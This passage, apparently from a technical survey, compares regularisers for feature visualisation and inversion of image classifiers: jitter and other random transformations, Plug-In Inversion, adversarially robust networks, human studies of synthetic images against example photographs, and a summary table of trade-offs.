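| 4 pixels | 71% | 0% |
| 8 pixels | 92% | 65% |
| 16 pixels | 98% | 91% |
| 64 pixels | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The first layer of AlexNet has a stride of four pixels, so the grid it leaves in the gradient repeats every four pixels, and four shifts cancel it. If a deeper layer leaves a grid that repeats every 16 pixels, most of that grid's coarsest component remains after the same four shifts.

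The equivalence fails for non-linear neurons. Smoothing the gradient leaves the energy and its minima unchanged, whereas averaging over shifts changes the energy. Jitter would not suppress a fine pattern that excites the neuron in every position, but a smoothing filter would still slow the pattern's growth.

### Why jitter is hard to classify

Baust and colleagues write that they can categorise almost all earlier methods "except for jitter regularization". They don't explain the exception, but their definitions suggest that jitter doesn't fit because it neither adds a penalty that depends only on the image nor changes the space of images or the distance between them.

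Mahendran and Vedaldi say that jitter has an "implicit form", apparently because their formula has no separate term for it. For inversion, one can make such a term appear. Let $\bar\Phi(x)$ be the average of the features over all shifts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\|\Phi(g(x)) - \Phi_0\|^2 = \|\bar\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_g\|\Phi(g(x)) - \bar\Phi(x)\|^2.$$

The last term penalises images whose features change when the image moves. It acts like an explicit penalty, but it depends on the network as well as the image.

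The reference photograph usually has positive energy under this formula, because its features change when it is shifted. This may be why Mahendran and Vedaldi get a slightly lower inversion error by switching jitter off for the last 50 steps.

They set the number of positions in each direction to about a quarter of the layer's stride, measured in image pixels. For AlexNet, this means no shift at the first convolution, up to 3 pixels in the middle layers and up to 7 from the last pooling layer onwards. They found that jitter generally made images crisper, especially in activation maximisation. For example, the image for AlexNet's "tree frog" neuron had larger and sharper structures with jitter than without. They explain that jitter counteracts the heavy downsampling in the early layers by interpolating between pixels during back-propagation.

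This evidence is visual. Jitter may add little where a filter already removes fine patterns, as in the experiments of Baust and colleagues.

### Rotations, changes of scale and noise

*Feature Visualization* calls the general approach "transformation robustness". Most of its images come from a search that applies these operations in order at every step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
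2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Rotation and rescaling complement the shifts because they move different parts of the image by different amounts. In an image 224 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 10 pixels but leaves the centre in place. A fine pattern therefore cannot stay aligned with the network's grid across the whole image.

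*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, particularly when combined with a general regulariser for high frequencies, and that adding Fourier coordinates improves the images further. Its timeline notes that Øygard, Tyka and Mordvintsev used jitter as well as their filters, so the quality of their images does not show how well the filters work alone.

Adding random noise to the pixels works differently, because the noise averages to zero and leaves the average of a linear activation unchanged. It can help only where the network is non-linear, by lowering the reward for patterns that depend on exact pixel values. Fort and Whitaker use noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, and estimate the average from 32 draws per step instead of one. They optimise an image 336 pixels wide and give the network 224-pixel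 windows of it, so that the shifts need no padding.

### Plug-In Inversion

*Plug-In Inversion* replaces penalties with transformations to avoid tuning a penalty weight for every network. Its main new transformation, ColorShift, multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between 0.37 and 2.72 and then subtracts a random number between −1 and 1. Each step randomly shifts the image, then averages the classification loss over up to 32 random colourings of it.

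The method also controls the object's position and size. For a 224-pixel image, the search starts with 28 by 28 pixels of noise. The first of seven stages enlarges this patch to 42 pixels, adds a border of noise to bring it to 56, and runs 400 steps of Adam. Each later stage enlarges the result and adds a new border. Without the borders, parts of the object scatter to the edges of the image, and without the enlargement, the edges can cut the object in two. Both devices restrict the images searched in the early stages, much as octaves do, rather than averaging over transformations.

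Ghiasi and colleagues, who designed ColorShift, conjecture that unnatural colours force the search to find meaningful structure, because realistic colours no longer suffice for a high class score. In one demonstration, they varied the weight of a total variation penalty. Without ColorShift, a small weight gave noisy images and a large weight gave blurry ones. With ColorShift, the weight hardly mattered and could be zero. But they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is easier to visualise than an ordinary network.

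The main results come from ordinary networks. Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the method's settings on a ResNet-50 and applied them unchanged to dozens of CNNs, vision transformers and networks built from fully connected layers. To compare the method with DeepDream, they generated one image per ImageNet class from each of two networks and classified the images with a range of other networks.

| Visualised network | Method | Inception Score | Top-1 | Top-5 |
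|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32, a vision transformer | Plug-In Inversion | 28.2 | 77.0% | 89.5% |
| | DeepDream | 2.7 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| ResMLP 36, fully connected layers | Plug-In Inversion | 6.8 | 49.2% | 62.0% |
| | DeepDream | 3.3 | 51.3% | 61.3% |

The gain for the vision transformer is large. For ResMLP the averages are about equal, although most of the judging networks did better on the images from Plug-In Inversion. DeepDream's results depend on its penalty weights, so tuning them better might narrow the gap.

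ColorShift also removes most of the information about which colours the neuron prefers, because the search favours images that activate it under many colourings. *Plug-In Inversion* suggests starting DeepInversion from its images, which made the colours and textures more natural while largely keeping the layout.

Other transformations have a similar drawback. If a neuron responds only to upright objects, averaging over large rotations would hide this. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) raises a related objection to a method that averages CLIP's features over many altered copies of an image, because the average is not the embedding (the list of numbers summarising an image) that CLIP normally computes.

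### How adversarial training changes the gradient

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on photographs. Adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the classification loss of a network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct class and $\delta$ is a small change to the photograph. At each training step, a short gradient search finds a change that makes the loss as large as it can, and the weights then adjust to reduce the loss on the altered photograph. People call the resulting network robust.

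A simple example shows why this can clean up the gradient. Suppose two patterns distinguish cats from dogs equally well and vary independently. A broad pattern has an average strength of 5 in cats and −5 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 5. A fine pattern has averages of 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear classifier gives the fine pattern ten times the weight, so activation maximisation raises it ten times as fast. But a change of size 1 can turn a typical cat's fine pattern from 0.5 to −0.5, while it can reduce the broad one only from 5 to 4. Adversarial training therefore gives the broad pattern more weight than the fine one, so following the gradient changes the broad pattern more.

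### Inverting robust networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and robust ResNet-50s in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained the robust ones with $\varepsilon = 3$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a $224 \times 224$ colour image, changes each value by about 2 of its 256 levels.

For inversion, they minimised the distance between features in the second-to-last layer, with no image penalty or transformations. They ran 10,000 steps, starting from another photograph or from noise. The search had a distance limit of 1,000, but this had no effect because no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart.

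The robust network gave images that resembled the target photograph, whatever the starting point. This also worked for classes absent from its training data and for structured random patterns. The ordinary network often gave images that still looked like the starting photograph, even though their features nearly matched the target's.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. With the ordinary network, the search came close to the target features after a small move, but with the robust network it needed a limit far larger than the changes used in training. This fits the linear theory, in which plain gradient descent ends at the exact match nearest to the start. For an ordinary network, almost any image has another image close to it whose features nearly match the target, so the search can reach a near-match without visibly changing the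 picture.

Activation maximisation showed the same contrast. In 200 steps, searches on the robust network produced recognisable patterns that were consistent across starting images. These patterns also appeared in the test photographs that most strongly activated the same neurons. The ordinary network gave images that looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. Images from an ordinary VGG16 with jitter and rotation were better, but Engstrom and colleagues judged them much less clear than those from the robust network. Apart from the distance measurements, this evidence comes from visual comparison of the images.

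### Class images from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated class images by lowering a robust network's classification loss for 60 steps. On ImageNet, their images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs, but their FID was much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. They explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident and so raise the Inception Score. The FID is therefore the better guide to realism here. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN had the higher Inception Score, at 9.2 against 7.5.

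This method still uses some prior information. Each search starts from a random image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real photographs of the class. The result must stay within a distance of 40 from that image, which is about a tenth of the pixel range if the change is spread evenly across the pixels. The starting image supplies typical colours and a rough layout, but it consists of blocks four pixels wide, so finer detail has to come from the classifier.

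A robust network can still learn misleading associations, and images generated using it can reveal them. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse and zebra classifier to resist a different type of small change, it appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and attempts to turn a zebra into a horse failed.

### Robust versions of newer networks

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* extends these results to CLIP and to DINO, a vision network trained without labels, by fine-tuning existing networks rather than training robust ones from scratch. Starting from a noisy grey image, a search on a robust CLIP model recovered a photograph's subjects, colours and structure, and small details such as text, from only 640 numbers. Different starting images gave slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same picture. Ordinary CLIP gave uninterpretable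 images, and the same difference appeared when searching for an image to match a text prompt, though the results were less realistic.

Robust networks do not always give clear images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses inversion from random noise to examine what networks learn when trained to imitate a robust teacher. Object shapes were clear in reconstructions of photographs that the student network could learn to classify robustly, but much less clear in reconstructions of the others.

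In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani and Muratore (2025) searched for images that change the features at one layer as much as possible while preserving a later neuron's activation. When they changed the features at deep layers of robust networks, the resulting images were much harder for people and other networks to classify. Ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. Robust networks may therefore be insensitive to some changes that matter to people, even though their inversions look natural.

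### Where the noise comes from

The ordinary and robust ResNet-50s have the same strides and pooling, so architecture alone cannot explain the noise. Much of it must come from the weights learned in ordinary training. Fort and Whitaker, citing work by Ilyas and colleagues, likewise describe both natural images and noise-like patterns as "genuinely predictive" of CLIP's features.

Architecture still contributes, since even an untrained ResNet-50 concentrates its gradient in fine patterns. Strides and pooling probably make such patterns easy to exploit. Adversarial training pushes the network to suppress them, but some traces of the architecture remain. Inversions of the robust DINO model, for example, often show square blocks, probably because this transformer divides its input into patches.

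*MAGIC* (2022) finds that gradients become more structured as the changes made to images in adversarial training grow. It cites two explanations of why this training helps. The network may learn more high-level features, or, as Kim and colleagues conjecture, training may keep the gradients closer to the set of natural images. The distance experiment lends some support to the first explanation, because it shows that the features themselves respond differently to large changes in the image, not just that the gradient looks cleaner.

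### Explaining an ordinary network

Engstrom and colleagues argue that visualisation without an image prior is more faithful to the network. But they also describe adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior on the features, so the assumption about what matters in an image is now in the network's weights rather than in the image optimisation.

This is useful to someone who can choose which network to deploy, but the robust ResNet-50 is less accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs. It classifies 57.9 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. On photographs altered by up to 3 units, the robust network classifies 35.2 per cent correctly and the ordinary one 0.1 per cent.

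Switching to a robust network does not help someone who must explain an ordinary network already in use. Suppose a hospital's classifier relies on a faint texture left by one type of scanner. A robust replacement might ignore the texture and produce clear images of anatomy, but those images would not explain the original classifier's mistakes. A neuron in one network also generally has no counterpart in the other.

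Fine-tuning can produce a closer substitute for the original network. FARE, a method in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models*, makes the network robust while keeping its features for unaltered photographs close to the original ones. Inverting the fine-tuned network can suggest what information those features hold. But the two networks still respond differently to small changes in the input, so the clean image produced by the inversion cannot show which fine patterns the original responds to.

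## How the two families compare in practice

An image may look clear because of the network under study, the regulariser, or both. To compare regularisers, researchers have measured how closely an image's features match the target, whether a second network recognises the image, how closely its statistics resemble those of photographs, and whether people who see it can predict what a neuron does. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

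### What each measure rewards

A method can score well and still produce a poor visualisation. An unregularised search achieves an excellent feature error or activation, but the image it returns looks like static. A method that ignored the network and returned a random ImageNet photograph of the target class would also score well. A second classifier would recognise these photographs as often as any others, and their statistics would be almost perfect, but they would contain no information about the network.

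Weakly regularised images therefore score better on feature error, while strongly regularised images score better on closeness to photographs. Checking whether a second network recognises the image guards against noise that fools the first, but it also gives typical content an advantage. The ranking can also depend on which networks are used, as it did when Baust and colleagues swapped the roles of VGG19 and DenseNet121. MACO scored much better than Fourier coordinates when the images were tested on other classifiers, but only slightly better on FID.

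A trained generator can behave much like a method that returns random photographs, so Bladon and Bent avoided GAN and diffusion priors when they visualised brain regions.

Asking people to predict a neuron's behaviour is closer to the purpose of visualisation, because people need information about the neuron to score well. This test still misses anything people cannot see, such as a faint texture. It differs from asking which image is easier to understand, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, or how well an image matches a word, as Görgün and colleagues did in their main study.

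### Changing the regulariser on a fixed task

Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, compared explicit and implicit regularisers on a single task. They generated counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a photograph that change a classifier's decision, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". The task combines feature inversion with activation maximisation, because the new image $x$ has to keep the features of the photograph $x_0$ while raising the score of another class $y$. Apart from the image prior, the energy is

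$$\lambda_1 \sum_l d\big(\Phi_l(x), \Phi_l(x_0)\big) + \lambda_2 M(x) + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}(x, y),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between features at layer $l$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss.

The term $M$ is an explicit penalty on images unlike the training data. Thiagarajan and colleagues trained a small network alongside the classifier to predict the size of the classifier's error on an image. A large predicted error suggests an unfamiliar image, and $M$ penalises the gap between the prediction and a chosen target value.

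They tried three image priors. One was a penalty on total variation and the pixel norm, and another was the deep image prior with a U-Net. The third was a coordinate network, which computes each pixel's colour from its position. To help it produce fine patterns, they converted each position $v$ into

$$z(v) = [a_1\cos(2\pi b_1^{\top}v),\; a_1\sin(2\pi b_1^{\top}v),\; \ldots]$$

with 256 random frequencies $b_j$, and used sine functions in place of rectifiers.

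Coordinate networks are closely related to update filtering. In the linear approximation used for the deep image prior, the search multiplies the image gradient by the matrix $JJ^{\top}$. With this conversion, the entry of $JJ^{\top}$ for two pixels depends only on the offset between them, so the method amounts to smoothing the gradient with a fixed filter.

The spread of the frequencies controls the width of this filter. Thiagarajan and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cycles per image width. The inner product of $z$ at two positions then falls off with the distance between them, roughly as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of $1/(2\pi \cdot 10)$ of the image width, or about 1.5 pixels in their 96-pixel images. Doubling the spread of the frequencies would halve this width.

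The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers, 5,000 photographs of people who were not smiling, and 800 photographs of melanomas, which the search had to turn into harmless moles. "Size" in the table is the squared difference between the photograph and the counterfactual. "Spread" is the share of the image inside a box that encloses all the noticeable changes. "Accuracy lost" is how far a new classifier, trained with counterfactuals in place of real photographs of one class, fell below the original classifier's accuracy on real photographs.

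| Regulariser | Size, faces | Spread, faces | Accuracy lost, faces | Accuracy lost, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation and norm | 0.36 | 0.43 | 31 points | 32 points |
| Deep image prior | 0.09 | 0.29 | 23 points | 28 points |
| Coordinate network | 0.11 | 0.28 | 26 points | 25 points |
| Deep image prior with $M$ | 0.19 | 0.26 | 15 points | 17 points |
| Coordinate network with $M$ | 0.22 | 0.18 | 8 points | 11 points |

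The two implicit priors did better than the pixel penalties, but adding the explicit penalty $M$ brought a larger gain. On faces, switching from pixel penalties to an implicit prior recovered 5 to 8 points of accuracy, and adding $M$ recovered another 8 to 18. For skin, the differences between the three methods without $M$ were smaller than the reported standard deviations of 12 to 15 points.

The comparison does not include total variation combined with $M$, so it doesn't show whether the best results need an implicit prior. Thiagarajan and colleagues also optimise the layers of the image-producing network in stages, which has no direct counterpart in a pixel search. Because each search is meant to stay close to a photograph, the prior matters less than in a search that starts from random noise.

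Without $M$, none of the priors produced a convincing smile. The deep image prior and the coordinate network gave cleaner images, but small, irrelevant changes were often enough to alter the classifier's decision. A natural-looking image can therefore produce the required output without a person being able to see why.

The accuracy measure rewards realistic smiles more than faithful explanations. If the original classifier relied on the tilt of the head, a faithful counterfactual would tilt the head, but the new classifier would learn little about smiling from it, so the counterfactual would score badly. In another demonstration, $M$ caused the search to fill in a photograph's missing pixels, making the face more realistic by adding content that the photograph lacked.

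Thiagarajan and colleagues present the method as needing only the trained classifier. But they train the error predictor together with the classifier, so anyone inspecting a finished network without such a predictor would need suitable data to train one.

### Seven methods side by side

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared seven methods on class neurons of CaffeNet: a penalty on pixel values, Gaussian blur, matching the colours of small patches to those in real photographs, total variation, a bias towards changes near the centre, starting from an average of training photographs, and a trained generator. They found that the generator gave the most natural colours and the most realistic overall structure.

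The three researchers call this a subjective judgement and give no scores. All had helped to develop the generator method. They used the classes for which earlier papers had images, rather than hand-picking their own.

The methods based on penalties, blur and patch colours tended to scatter several pieces of a bell pepper across the image. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned what a whole pepper looks like, or only local features such as shiny green skin. The fragments could also come from the search, since adding another piece easily raises the score when each pixel can change separately. The generator's coherent pepper does not show that the network learned the whole shape, because that shape may come from the generator.

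They also observe that the generator's images resemble the nine photographs that most strongly excite the same neuron. They argue that synthesising images is still useful because photographs can be ambiguous. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. A synthetic image should show only what the neuron responds to.

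### Synthetic images against example photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people learn more from synthetic images or from photographs. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

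Borowski and colleagues generated the synthetic images with the method of Olah and colleagues, which combines Fourier coordinates with random transformations. They used its published settings and added a term that makes images of the same channel differ. The example photographs came from ImageNet.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs judged 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident, and they gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any example images, they were close to chance.

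In the second experiment, 23 people scored 72 and 91 per cent when they saw the same number of images as before. When they saw only one strongly exciting image of each kind, the scores were closer, at about 65 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than lay participants. Results were slightly better for channels chosen because their visualisations looked clear than for random ones, but the difference was not significant.

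Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. They add that they chose test photographs with extreme activations to make the task easy, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to those expected in ordinary use.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the experiment online with 260 people and found an even larger gap. They then designed a task that should favour synthetic images if such images isolate what causes a response. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square 40 per cent of its width covered in a different place, and chose the version they thought would excite the channel more.

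| Task | Participants | No examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between photographs, first experiment | 10 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between photographs, second experiment | 23 | – | 72% | 91% |
| Choose between photographs, online | 260 | – | 65% | 84% |
| Choose between covered versions | 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the covering task, synthetic images and photographs helped participants equally, but not much. Always choosing the version that left the main object more visible was correct about 63 per cent of the time, without any example images. Two of the researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

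Two further conditions tested popular ways to make examples more informative. One showed five photographs with four synthetic images, and the other blurred each photograph except the patch that activated the channel most. Neither improved on plain photographs. The mixed condition matters because researchers often recommend looking at both kinds of image.

The covering task cannot isolate a small feature because it uses a large square, and the experiment tested only 18 channels of one network. Different parts of a photograph can also excite a channel almost equally, and participants tended to do better when the two activations differed more.

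Fel and colleagues later used a similar task with class neurons and found that MACO's images helped while ordinary Fourier images did not. The choice of regulariser can therefore affect how much people learn. But Fel and colleagues compared MACO only with Fourier images and with no images, so their result does not show that MACO would do better than example photographs.

### A larger study of nine networks

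The early human studies used GoogLeNet, the network for which Olah and colleagues had mainly developed their method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks and 767 units. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

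People shown photographs answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network tested. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the earlier visual evidence that robust networks give clearer images. But the robust network's images were still much less informative than photographs.

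The synthetic images also became less helpful as the networks' classification accuracy rose. This may be due as much to the regulariser as to the networks, since most of its settings came from work on GoogLeNet. The 2023 study adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but left the rest of the method largely unchanged.

In two networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Both kinds of example seem to show what activates a unit most strongly, but reveal much less about how it responds to other images.

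### Whether networks process synthetic images like photographs

People might fail to predict a neuron's behaviour because they misread an accurate image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested without human participants whether a synthetic image of a class activates the same neurons as photographs of that class. They generated the synthetic images for GoogLeNet's class neurons, again using the method of Olah and colleagues.

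For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average for two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{syn}}$ for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. The score for a layer is

$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

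A score of 1 means the network processes the synthetic image as it would another photograph of the class. A score of 0 means the image has no more in common with these photographs than a photograph of something else does.

The scores were close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may have unusual colours and edges, but expect it to resemble photographs in the layers that detect parts of objects. They conclude that the method does not explain how networks process natural images, and recommend it for exploring a network rather than for confirming hypotheses.

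The test measures something that single-layer feature error does not, but it also favours strong priors. A random photograph of the class would score about 1 without revealing anything about the network. VITAL would probably do well too, because it matches activations at several depths to those of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues state that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an image to be trustworthy.

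### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what one could learn from a perfect search. Suppose it finds the images that give a neuron its highest and lowest activation, along with those two values. Guessing the midpoint of the values for a new image is then wrong by at most half the range. They prove that no other way of using the visualisation guarantees a smaller error if all one knows is that the function is a neural network. For any network, another exists with the same two images and values for which the guess is wrong by at least this much on some image.

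Even if we assume the function is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, the guarantee fails for inputs with more than one dimension. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and one neuron computes $0.99x_1 + 0.01x_2$ while another computes $0.01x_1 + 0.99x_2$. Both neurons reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But when only the first pixel is white, the first neuron gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01.

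A penalty can recover the missing information in this example. Maximising $w^{\top}x - \lambda\|x\|^2$, as in Simonyan and colleagues' method, gives $x = w/(2\lambda)$ as long as these values lie within the allowed range. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the results are $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0.99)$, which identify the two neurons. A regularised image can therefore carry more information about a neuron than its true maximum. This works because the neuron is linear and the penalty is known, whereas many different non-linear functions can share the same regularised maximum.

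The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, people correctly predicted far more often than chance which photograph would excite a channel, so visualisations of real networks are more informative than the worst case allows. The theorem still explains why a visualisation alone cannot establish how a neuron will respond to a new image.

### Combining regularisers

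Many researchers combine the two families. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, visualised a network built from transformer modules, in which each patch of the image takes its own path from module to module. They recorded the paths for a photograph, started from noise and searched for an image whose patches would take the same paths. Their search has these components:

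- Fourier coordinates with weights that fall as $1/f$, and a fixed matrix to decorrelate colours.
- Random shifts of 6 pixels, rotations of up to 10 degrees and changes of scale of up to 10 per cent.
- The random colour changes from *Plug-In Inversion*, and pixel noise whose variance falls steadily from 1 to 0.
- A smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.01.

The search runs for 2,048 steps of Adam with a step size of 0.001. The Fourier coordinates are an implicit regulariser, the penalty is an explicit one, and the random transformations change the data term. Cowsik and colleagues call the penalty total variation, but it sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is the quadratic smoothness penalty.

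The quadratic penalty works well with these coordinates. It weights a pattern's power by about $f^2$, and each pattern's strength is its coefficient divided by $f$, so the penalty penalises all coefficients roughly equally if one ignores colour mixing and the final sigmoid. The coordinates make coarse patterns grow first, and the penalty limits how far every pattern can grow.

Three examples show how much the paths preserve. The network classified the reconstruction of a hummingbird correctly, took a Welsh springer spaniel for another breed of dog, and labelled bell peppers "spotlight". The reconstructions had the wrong colours, with pink peppers instead of yellow and a white dog instead of black. Cowsik and colleagues take this as a sign that the paths depend on meaningful boundaries. But the random colour changes used as a regulariser also hide colour preferences, so they could explain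 the loss of colour. Repeating the search without these changes would test this.

Bladon and Bent also add a penalty to Fourier coordinates, in their case on the sum of the squared coefficients. They chose the smallest penalty weight that visibly reduced fine texture without affecting coarse structure. They do not mention weighting the coefficients by frequency. Without that weighting, the penalty applies equally to coarse and fine patterns, so it would limit contrast more than texture.

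The table summarises the practical differences between the methods. "Data" means what the visualisation needs besides the trained network.

| Method | What it changes | Main settings | Cost | Data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on pixel differences | Energy | Weight, exponent | Low | None | Blur or spikes, repeated parts |
| Smoothing the image | Energy, in effect | Filter width, step size | Low | None | Lost detail |
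| Smoothing the gradient | Distance between images | Filter width, number of steps | Low | None | Fine patterns, leftover starting noise |
| Weighted Fourier coordinates | Coordinates | Frequency weights, number of steps | Low | Colour statistics | Repeated objects, fine texture in some newer networks |
| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | Reachable images | Crops, noise | Low | Average spectrum of photographs | Repeated patterns, no unusual spectra |
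| Untrained network | Coordinates | Architecture, number of steps | Minutes per image | None | Invented texture |
| Coordinate network | Coordinates | Spread of frequencies, architecture | An extra network at every step | None | Changes too small to interpret |
| Trained generator | Reachable images | Choice of code, limits on the code | Costly training, then moderate | Large photograph collection | Added context, unfamiliar objects missing |
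| Diffusion model | Distribution of sampled images | Strength of guidance | High time and memory | Pre-trained model | Content the neuron ignores |
| Matching feature statistics | Energy | Layers, weights, batch size | Under a minute to several minutes | Stored statistics or reference photographs | Typical backgrounds, lost spatial structure |
| Random transformations | Data term | Kinds and ranges | Low, but grows with draws per step | None | Hidden preferences for colour or orientation |
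| Adversarial training | Network under study | Size of the changes resisted | Retraining | Training photographs | Explains a different network |
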